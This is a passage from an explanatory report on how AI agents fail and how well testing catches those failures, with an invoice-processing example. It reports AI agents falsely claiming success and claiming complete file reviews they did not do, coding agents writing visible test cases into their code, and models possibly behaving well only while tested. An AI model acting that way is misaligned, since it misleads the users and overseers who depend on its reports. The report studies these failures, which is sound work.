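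*LEGO* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes an error much like the invoice agent's, in which a model identifies the general rule correctly but does not check whether an exception overrides it. This error is partly a failure of recall and partly one of application. The model might explain the exception correctly if someone asked about it, but an invoice contains no such question. Calderon and colleagues asked for each fact directly, so their results probably overstate how often a model would think of a rule unprompted.

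Medical training data also affects the balance between knowledge errors and reasoning errors. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026), most failures in every version of a medical model were knowledge errors. Training on textbook-style material increased the share of reasoning errors, as if the model had acquired knowledge it could not use. Training on clinical cases reduced the total number of errors and the share due to missing knowledge.

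The building firm could find its agent's problem in three steps. First, it could ask the model, with no invoices in the prompt, which building work has a special VAT rule. A correct answer would show that the model has learned the rule. Next, it could tell the agent to list any special VAT rules before calculating. If the error disappears, the agent had failed to recall the rule. Finally, it could put the full rule in the prompt. If the agent still charges VAT on the wrong jobs, it is misapplying the rule, and a search tool would not fix the error.

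### What goes wrong in engineering design

The largest error categories in engineering were also knowledge and application, with calculation far behind. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, gave models 101 design tasks in nine fields, including robotics, control systems and computer chips. A program tested each design, in many cases by simulating it. The best model, o3, passed 34.4% of the time. The researchers then read the failures of three other models and labelled the errors by hand. The full results for two of them were:

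| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing domain knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Violating a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Relying on a textbook solution that did not fit | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Inventing equations, parameters or designs | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Calculation | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

For each of the three models, missing knowledge and violated constraints together made up about 55–67% of the errors. Calculation errors made up at most 9% (for o4-mini). These figures appear to be shares of labels, not of failed designs, because one failed design could have several labels and each column adds up to about 100%.

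The task description stated the constraints, so a model that exceeded a weight limit or budget had the information and did not use it. The 55–67% therefore does not measure missing knowledge, which accounts for less than a third of the labels in the table. Even that category may include facts that the model had stored but did not recall, because a person reading a failed design cannot tell whether the model lacked a fact or failed to recall it.

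Feedback helped with many of the failures. When Guo and colleagues gave the models their test results and let them revise, o3 passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset after ten rounds, so it evidently knew enough to finish many designs it had first got wrong. On analogue circuits, however, models still failed after ten rounds, as we would expect if they lacked something essential. These models date from early 2025, so the mix of errors may have changed since.

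### Why training produces invented facts

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers a two-stage explanation, first published as a preprint in 2025, of why a model that lacks a fact makes one up. The first stage covers pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and shows that even perfectly accurate training text leads to false statements.

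The argument links two tasks: producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| as the number of statements in each. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Suppose we test this judge on a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. If the judge is wrong in a share J of cases, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

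2J − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often things are true. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it considers individually more likely than 1/|E| and the share of the text those statements actually make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test mixes statements. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes it with probability 1/(2|E|), half that threshold. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model has assigned each a low probability. But a calibrated model assigns its low-probability statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. When there are few valid ones, they can account for only a little of that total, and the rest goes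 to errors.

Suppose a model must name somebody's birthday and has no information about it. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the valid one. Half of the test consists of valid statements, so the judge is wrong in half of all cases and J is 0.5. The bound on the model's error rate is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

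For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further questions of the same kind will be about people missing from that text, and the model will get at least about 20% wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

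This part of the argument covers facts that a model never learned, so it explains little of what Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia facts, nearly all of which frontier models had stored. It is more relevant to errors about an obscure tax ruling. It also applies only to well-calibrated pretrained models. Later training could in principle remove the invented facts, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements.

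### Why later training does not remove them

The argument's second stage is that developers choose and improve models using tests that reward guessing over abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

Two of OpenAI's models show how this can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini often declined to answer, while o4-mini almost always guessed. The last two columns apply a penalty for each wrong answer to the same results:

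| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

Ordinary grading ranks o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Any substantial penalty reverses the order.

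Kalai and colleagues propose to add such a penalty to existing benchmarks and to state it in each question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points.

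A firm can set the penalty from its own costs. If a correct batch of invoices saves £100 of a bookkeeper's time and a wrong one costs £2,800, the penalty is 28 times the reward. The agent should submit its total only if the total has more than a 28/29 chance (about 97%) of being right, and otherwise ask the bookkeeper.

### Do models behave differently when they know the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared single answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They ran both versions with the usual question and with the scoring rule added:

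| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated: single answer | Accuracy, rule not stated: safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1: single answer | Score, stated penalty of 1: safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about ordinary rankings would not adopt it. But it raised every score when the stated penalty was applied. Stating the penalty in the question also helped by itself. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5's single answers scored 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty and would have scored 0.05 when it did not.

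The same experiment raises an objection to the theory. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. A model with accurate estimates of its chance of being right could have avoided this by following the instructions. Either these models' estimates were wrong or the models failed to act on them. Better grading would not fix that immediately, but it might over time if developers used it to train models.

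*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the claim that incentives matter, and does so more directly than the SimpleQA experiment, which involved no training.

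In practice, users rarely state how costly a mistake would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well under an explicit rule may still guess in ordinary use. The three possible grades also leave no room for useful hedges such as "probably 1910". Public benchmarks are not solely to blame, because developers decide what to reward in their own training. GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, shows that a developer can release a model that guesses less even though this lowers its accuracy score. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have an interest in how much blame falls on benchmarks rather than developers.

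### Agents' confidence in their own work

Pass-or-fail grading gives an agent no reason to abstain, whether by asking for help or by reporting that it could not finish. Kalai and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing software, gives zero to both a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty.

Agents are also poor judges of whether they have succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the probability that it was correct.

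| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers could read the code but not run tests, so an agent with more access might do better. Still, when most repairs fail, a reviewer without evidence should give a low estimate.

Under a penalty of 3, an agent that trusted Gemini's average estimate of 77% would submit its work and expect to gain 0.08 points per task. At the actual success rate of 22%, it would lose 2.12 points. If the firm corrected the estimates using past results, for example by treating 77% as 22%, the agent would abstain on nearly everything, because the estimates barely distinguished good repairs from bad ones. When one successful and one failed repair were picked at random, the successful one had the higher estimate only 51–58% of the time, compared with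 50% by chance.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped. In one case, a reviewer gave a plausible-looking one-line change an 85% chance of working. When told to find problems, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and it lowered its estimate to 25%. The repair had failed. With GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, so the model became less confident but no better at spotting failures. With the other two models, the estimates fell further for bad repairs, but the differences were not statistically significant.

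Other measurements also found overconfidence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under three methods, although it was still useful for ranking tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agents' predicted scores with their actual scores. Agents were overconfident on average, and more reasoning made almost no difference, but fuller information about the task reduced the error. An invoice agent might therefore judge its work better if the firm told it exactly how the accounts department would check the total.

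Some of the missing information may be inside the model. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activity of three small models as they worked with databases, Python and command lines. These predictions were consistently more accurate than those based on the models' text. If larger models are similar, they are overconfident partly because their text leaves out signs of trouble that are present in their internal activity.

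### Declaring success without checking

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent relies on such a judgement. They used the failure categories of Cemri, Pan and colleagues to analyse 310 runs in which an agent looked for the causes of faults in business computer systems. The strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, in which the agent declared success without properly checking the facts. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found the same for the same three models. Gemini 3 Flash often found the right signals but stopped before confirming them. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones.

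This correlation is partly a matter of definition, since an agent that finishes with a wrong answer has almost necessarily failed to verify it, whatever caused the error. Sebin and colleagues also classify incorrect verification inconsistently, first as fatal and later as recoverable, because it also appears in successful runs. The finding therefore does not establish that better checking would have saved most of the failed runs, but it does support their advice to let an agent finish only when a tool provides evidence, such as a cleared alert.

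Poor checking leads to the false reports of success that Advani measured. Besides the customer service tasks described earlier, Advani examined AppWorld, where agents use simulated email, shopping and payment apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of failed runs, excluding those in which they stopped without recording anything. These agents used old models such as GPT-4o, but newer models in the customer service tasks also falsely claimed success, including models that used reasoning. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate there, falsely claiming success in 79% of its failures.

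An agent may believe a false report because it misread a result, but that explanation is less likely when the report contradicts the agent's own record of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a company's billing code or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

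By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the final report explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. Claude Fable 5 read every file in 47 of 100 runs, more than any other model, but falsely claimed a complete review in 39. Grok 4.6 made explicit false claims in only 8 runs but did not mention the unread files in 54. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

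These models could open files, so leaving some unread is not clearly a capability failure. The agent's context showed which files it had opened, so its false claims were not guesses about an unknown fact. Training that rewards the appearance of success could explain both behaviours, but Smyth and colleagues did not test what caused them.

A second model is a poor safeguard against such claims. Advani had five models judge, using several prompts, whether customer service agents had succeeded. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious only 65% of the time. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple statistical classifier that counted words and word pairs picked out the false success 83% of the time on tasks it had not seen in training. But it needed labelled examples from the same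 kind of work, and it would still miss many false reports.

A program could compare the files the invoice agent opened with the 30 invoices in the folder. This would catch any invoice the agent never opened, however confident its closing message. It would not catch the £2,800 overpayment, because the agent could read every page and still miss the VAT exception.

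## Do tests catch these failures before release?

If a tester had found the VAT error before the building firm started using its agent, the error would have cost the firm nothing. There are good reasons to expect testers to find most capability failures this early. A model often fails at tasks beyond its ability, and it fails again when the tester repeats them. The tester can also check the output against a known answer. A model with a harmful disposition could recognise a test and behave well during it and badly afterwards, but recognising a test doesn't help a model that can't total 300 invoices. A model might fail on purpose, but that would lead testers to overcount capability failures.

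This argument applies to an agent's wrong answers, but not to what the agent says about its work. An agent that falsely claims to have read every file may be more candid when it recognises a test, because whether it makes that claim depends partly on its disposition. The argument also holds only if testers run enough tests, the tests resemble the real work, and the answers used for grading are correct.

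### How many runs it takes to see a failure

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. It gets through one run without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that testers see at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per run | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | In 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
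|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | practically 100% | 9 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

For rare failures, the last column is close to 3/p, so if an agent fails a tenth as often, testers need ten times as many runs to find a failure. An invoice agent that reads 99% of invoices correctly gets about 26% of 30-invoice batches wrong, so ten test batches would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. An agent with GPT-5's error rate on the running sum, roughly one in 10,000 steps, would get only 0.3% of batches wrong, and testers would need about 1,000 batches for the same chance. If a vendor's customers processed 100,000 batches a year, they would get about 300 wrong totals.

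The formula also assumes that the checker detects every failure. If it detects only a share d of them, p becomes p × d. A checker that recalculates the tax without the special VAT rule will miss the £2,800 error however many times the test is run, because d is zero for that error.

Testing different tasks can also catch failures that repeating one task would miss. Suppose an unusual VAT exception affects one batch in 200, and the agent gets every affected batch wrong. If testers pick one batch at random and run it 100 times, they have a 0.5% chance of finding the problem. If they run 100 different batches once each, they have a 39% chance. Testers can find slips by repeating a task, because slips can occur in any batch. But they can find a mismatch only if they include the kind of task the model can't do, and a single run of it may be enough.

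### Predicting failures on tasks nobody has run

Testers can't try every task an agent will meet, so it would help to predict failures from the tasks themselves. That requires measuring what a task demands without looking at how models perform on it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*), measured task demands and model abilities on the same scales, so a model-task mismatch can be measured as the gap between them.

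They wrote 18 scales, each with a rubric that describes demand levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Five cover areas of knowledge, with law and business under applied sciences. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. The scale for length helps separate slips from a lack of reasoning. The earlier preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gives the example of a question made of ten simple additions, which is longer than a single addition but demands no more quantitative reasoning.

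GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The resulting collection is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on it and plotted how each model's success rate fell as demand rose on each scale. At each level of a scale, they counted only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level, so that the scale being tested was the most likely reason for a failure. They fitted an S-shaped curve, like the one for capabilities in the first section, and took the model's ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon uses the same 50% point, with human working time as its only scale.

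Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. It answered 62% of the questions behind that figure correctly. If testers added many copies of the level-5 questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. An ability is thus easier to carry over to new tasks than an average score, which depends on the mix of questions.

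The scales also explain why a model can score very differently on two tests that supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the hard olympiad problems demand about 4 and sometimes 5.

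For the invoice agent, we could find a mismatch by subtracting the task's demands from the model's abilities. Suppose a batch of invoices requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning for the arithmetic and level 4 in applied sciences for the tax law, and the model's abilities are 4.5 and 3. The model has 2.5 levels to spare in arithmetic but is one level short in tax law, so improving its arithmetic wouldn't help.

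Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each language model to estimate its chance of answering a given question correctly, using the question's demand levels and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. When the predictor compared a question the language model got right with one it got wrong, it gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for tasks left out of the training data and 75% for whole benchmarks left out. A much larger predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

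The predicted success rates were also accurate on average, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. A firm could therefore more reliably estimate how many of its tasks an agent will fail than identify which ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to correspond to the two models' pairwise scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but those scores are not the share of predictions that were correct.

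ADeLe has so far covered text questions, not agents that use tools over many steps. The best of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, and the collection has few questions above level 5, which are needed to find the limits of current models. In the preprint, predictions for new benchmarks worsened more for reasoning models than for others. In the invoice agent's case, a rater that doesn't know the VAT exception may mistake the task for an ordinary sum and rate its demand for tax knowledge as low, so the prediction would fail for the same reason as the agent.

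### Agents that succeed once and fail later

Most published benchmarks give one success rate from one run of each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton argue that this leaves out much of what users need to know. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a general-assistant test, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times with the usual wording, and also tried rephrased instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

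Their measure of consistency for one task is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs have the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. An agent that always fails scores 1, so consistency says nothing about whether the agent is any good, but it does show whether one run is a fair guide to the next.

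By this measure, even the newest models were only modestly consistent. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled faulty tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. A firm that tests its agent with one carefully written prompt may therefore miss failures that occur when employees phrase requests in their own words.

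Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was after each task. Besides calibration, they measured discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

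A single test run can miss a failure that occurs inconsistently, but repeated runs reveal it easily. If an agent fails a task 40% of the time, ten runs have a more than 99% chance of including at least one failure. Poor discrimination is a more lasting problem, because nobody can then rely on the agent to flag the failures that the tests missed. Both findings come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold might change them.

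### Ordinary requests in messy workspaces

Tests may also miss failures because they are tidier than real work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) consists of 100 everyday tasks, which its developers modelled on what people commonly ask personal assistants to do, drawing on over 10 million requests. Most tasks start with a folder of emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages, typically 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. An agent passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. The December 2026 version covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models.

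Agents passed 42.9% of attempts, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5%. Most of its failures recurred when the task was repeated. When it attempted the same task three times with the same settings, all three attempts failed 24.9% of the time. If every attempt had the same 62.5% chance of success, this would happen only about 5% of the time.

ShellBench shows that serious failures survive until release, since the leading models were already on sale. A developer may know that a model fails a third of such tasks and release it anyway because it is still useful, so the results don't show that testers had overlooked the failures. ShellBench also shows that 100 well-chosen tasks are enough to expose them.

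Scoring only correctness would have missed some of these failures. Among attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% broke a safety requirement, for example by disclosing private information in an email. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts produced a plan that didn't account for collecting a child from school. Such a plan may look complete to anyone who doesn't know the child needs collecting.

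A high failure rate can also make agents look less capable than they are. In one task, agents must find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. One restaurant is open according to a saved listing, but an email says it is closed for a private event. Another has a free table only at a distant branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220. In 518 attempts, their only mistake was leaving out some of the requested files that supported the choice. That is a failure to follow instructions, but the 26% pass rate alone doesn't show that agents almost always chose the right restaurant.

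### Passing the examples without doing the job

Tests lose much of their value once a developer or an agent starts working towards them. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by having them build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about databases. For each job, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and could submit its work repeatedly for scoring on those two. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six unseen cases.

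Of the 50 attempts to build an agent from nothing, 11 produced agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged only 9.9 on the unseen ones. One of these agents had the two examples written into its code. On two jobs, going from no examples to two raised scores by about 30 points, but four examples were no better than two for one job and worse for the other. With only three builds for each number of examples, that drop could be chance.

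The fall from 90 to 10 overstates how much the agents had adapted to the examples, because the unseen cases deliberately covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. Wang and colleagues also selected the builds with the highest visible scores, some of which were probably high by luck. In a second set of jobs, coding agents had to improve an existing agent, and the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. Scores rose by 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. One agent sorted requests by keyword into the categories it had seen. It gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

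Reviewing the agents' code did little to identify the ones that would fail when run. A language model scored the source code of the agents built from scratch. Excluding agents from the weakest builder, its scores averaged 44.2 for agents that scored zero on the unseen cases and 45.8 for the rest. More than half of the recorded runs on unseen cases failed a basic check, nearly all because the new agent crashed or ran out of time.

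A coding agent's own tests are weak evidence that its code works, too. *FeatureArc* (2026) gives agents software features to develop over several stages. The agents' work passed the hidden tests for a new feature 52.9% of the time when their own final tests had passed, and 47.9% when those tests had failed. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests.

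Professionally written tests can also have gaps. *SWE-Gate* (2026) took the usual tests of whether a software repair works and added tests of further constraints. Of 644 repairs that passed the usual tests, 221 (about a third) failed the added ones.

In all three studies, the tests that found the failures were ones the agent had never seen or ones that covered more of the requirement. If the building firm adjusts its prompt until the agent gets the same 30 invoices right, the firm has good evidence about those invoices, but it needs fresh batches to learn how the agent will handle new ones.

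### Twenty-two incidents that the tests missed

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one agent system in daily use, a personal assistant that Wu operates. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, collects information and sends summaries to a phone. It had 4,286 unit tests, which automatically check separate pieces of code, and 827 other checks. Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong while the automatic indicators showed no problem. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of them.

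In one case, a damaged character made a request fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where the system kept its research notes. A language model, asked to find trends in those notes, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In another case, a program found each part of the model's reply by counting lines. The model occasionally left out a line, a small error that the program made worse by putting every later part in the wrong place.

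Wu's study is weaker evidence than it first appears. Wu included only incidents that had got past the automatic checks, so the unit tests were certain to have caught almost none of them. The study covers one system, and Wu classified the incidents with Claude's help and without independent reviewers. Most of the incidents were ordinary software faults, such as a finished job that nobody had scheduled. Only four involved made-up content, and in one of those a simple backup script, not a language model, produced it. Unit tests also check code rather than whether a model can do a task, so the incidents are little help in estimating how many capability failures a good task suite would miss.

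Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and asked whether the system's broader checks, as they stood before each incident, could have caught it. They could not have fully caught any of the 15, though they could have given a partial warning for two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking that aspect of the system. With the new checks Wu later added, the system would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. Tests are evidently much better at preventing known failures from returning than at finding failures that nobody has imagined.

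Wu tests each new check by deliberately breaking the system to see whether the check reports the fault. This revealed that 67 checks had been running empty code for months, so they always passed. The building firm could test its checker this way by giving it 57912.00, the wrong total produced by charging VAT on everything. If the checker accepts that figure, its d for this error is zero, and the firm knows that its previous test results can't show whether the VAT rule was followed.

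### False alarms and false reassurance

A model can fail a test because the test itself is faulty. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that human experts had already screened for faulty tasks. By early 2026, the best models solved about 80% of them and were improving slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82), and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

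In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

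These faults weaken the argument that repeated failure confirms a mismatch, since a faulty test also makes a model fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Without the faulty tasks, agents were significantly more accurate. They also seemed better calibrated, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

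Language models used as graders also make mistakes. Koc and colleagues had people recheck a sample of their grader's decisions on individual requirements. The reviewers confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails, so about one in five fails was wrong. These mistakes add up when an agent must meet every requirement. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of the requirements an agent has met, a perfect answer to a task with eight requirements will fail about 15% of the time.

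Contamination, by contrast, hides failures. A test item is contaminated if the model saw it, or its solution, during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce specific details of some SWE-bench tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't explicitly requested in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A model can pass a contaminated test without being able to do similar work on new software. Grading that rewards lucky guesses can also hide a lack of knowledge.

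OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair can pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes could be due to incomplete tests, contamination, or good guesses at unstated requirements.

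Poor elicitation can also make a capable model look incapable. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared published results on SWE-bench and found that the same model's scores differed by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds, while the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified were within 8.8 points of each other. The entries came from different teams, so the scaffold may not have caused the whole 29.8-point difference. In ShellBench, which varied the settings systematically, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort and 66.4% at its highest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 29.8% to 48.9%.

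A tester who used the lowest effort setting would report failures that customers could avoid by raising it. Testing at the highest setting is more dangerous, because a customer who runs the agent at the lowest to save money will meet failures that the tests never showed.

Evaluators can often tell which explanation is right by reading transcripts, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. A transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, tool calls and results. For the invoice agent, it would show whether the agent misread an amount, never opened a file, or gave a correct total that the grader rejected. Successful runs deserve the same attention, since OpenAI found the remembered `edit_only` setting in the reasoning behind a solution. By contrast, Koc and colleagues point out that their counts for the restaurant task can't show which files an agent read or why it left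 one out.

Reading transcripts takes time, and Luan and colleagues found that people sorting failed runs can disagree about the causes. Language models now do some of the reading. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After agents checked these further, a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 judged 249 broken, so the agent-assisted review had, if anything, undercounted the broken tasks.

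### Which failures testers can find early

The claim of early discovery holds for failures that are frequent on tasks in the test, provided that the answer key is right and the firm releases the same set-up that it tested. It is much weaker for rare slips and for unusual cases that nobody thought to include. For the invoice agent, the differences are large:

| Failure | How often it occurs | What testers need to find it |
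|---|---|---|
| Misreads or skips 1 invoice in 100 | 26% of batches | About 10 batches with verified totals |
| Misreads or skips 1 invoice in 10,000 | 0.3% of batches | About 1,000 batches with verified totals |
| Charges VAT on all building work | Every batch with work under the special rule | One such batch, and an answer key from someone who knows the rule |
| Misses an exception that affects 1 batch in 200 | Every affected batch | About 600 different batches, or a tester who thinks of the exception |
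| Claims to have read a file it never opened | Depends on the model and the task | A record of the files it opened |

A firm can therefore find the £2,800 error easily if its accountant prepares the answer key, but finding it is nearly impossible if another language model with the same gap prepares the key. How often the error occurs hardly matters. A small test written by someone who knows the trade may reveal more mismatches than thousands of runs on invoices that all follow the general rule.

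None of these studies measured what share of capability failures developers find before release. To measure this, a developer would have to publish both its test records for each task and the failures that customers later report. The test records would have to include the number of runs, the scaffold, the reasoning effort, the grader's decisions, and the failures that the developer fixed before release. Without those fixed failures, the data would omit the tests' successes and make the tests look worse than they were, as happened with Wu's incidents. Wu suggests that incident reports also state how long each failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

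With such records, a developer could check whether the detection formula is right. For each failure in either list, the developer would run the task many times on the version it had tested, estimate p, and calculate how likely the original tests were to reveal the failure. Among failures with a calculated chance of about 95%, roughly one in 20 should have gone unnoticed until after release. If half of them did, the tests must have differed from customers' work or the graders must have missed errors, and more runs of the same tests would not have helped.

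## Does handing arithmetic to code remove the failure?

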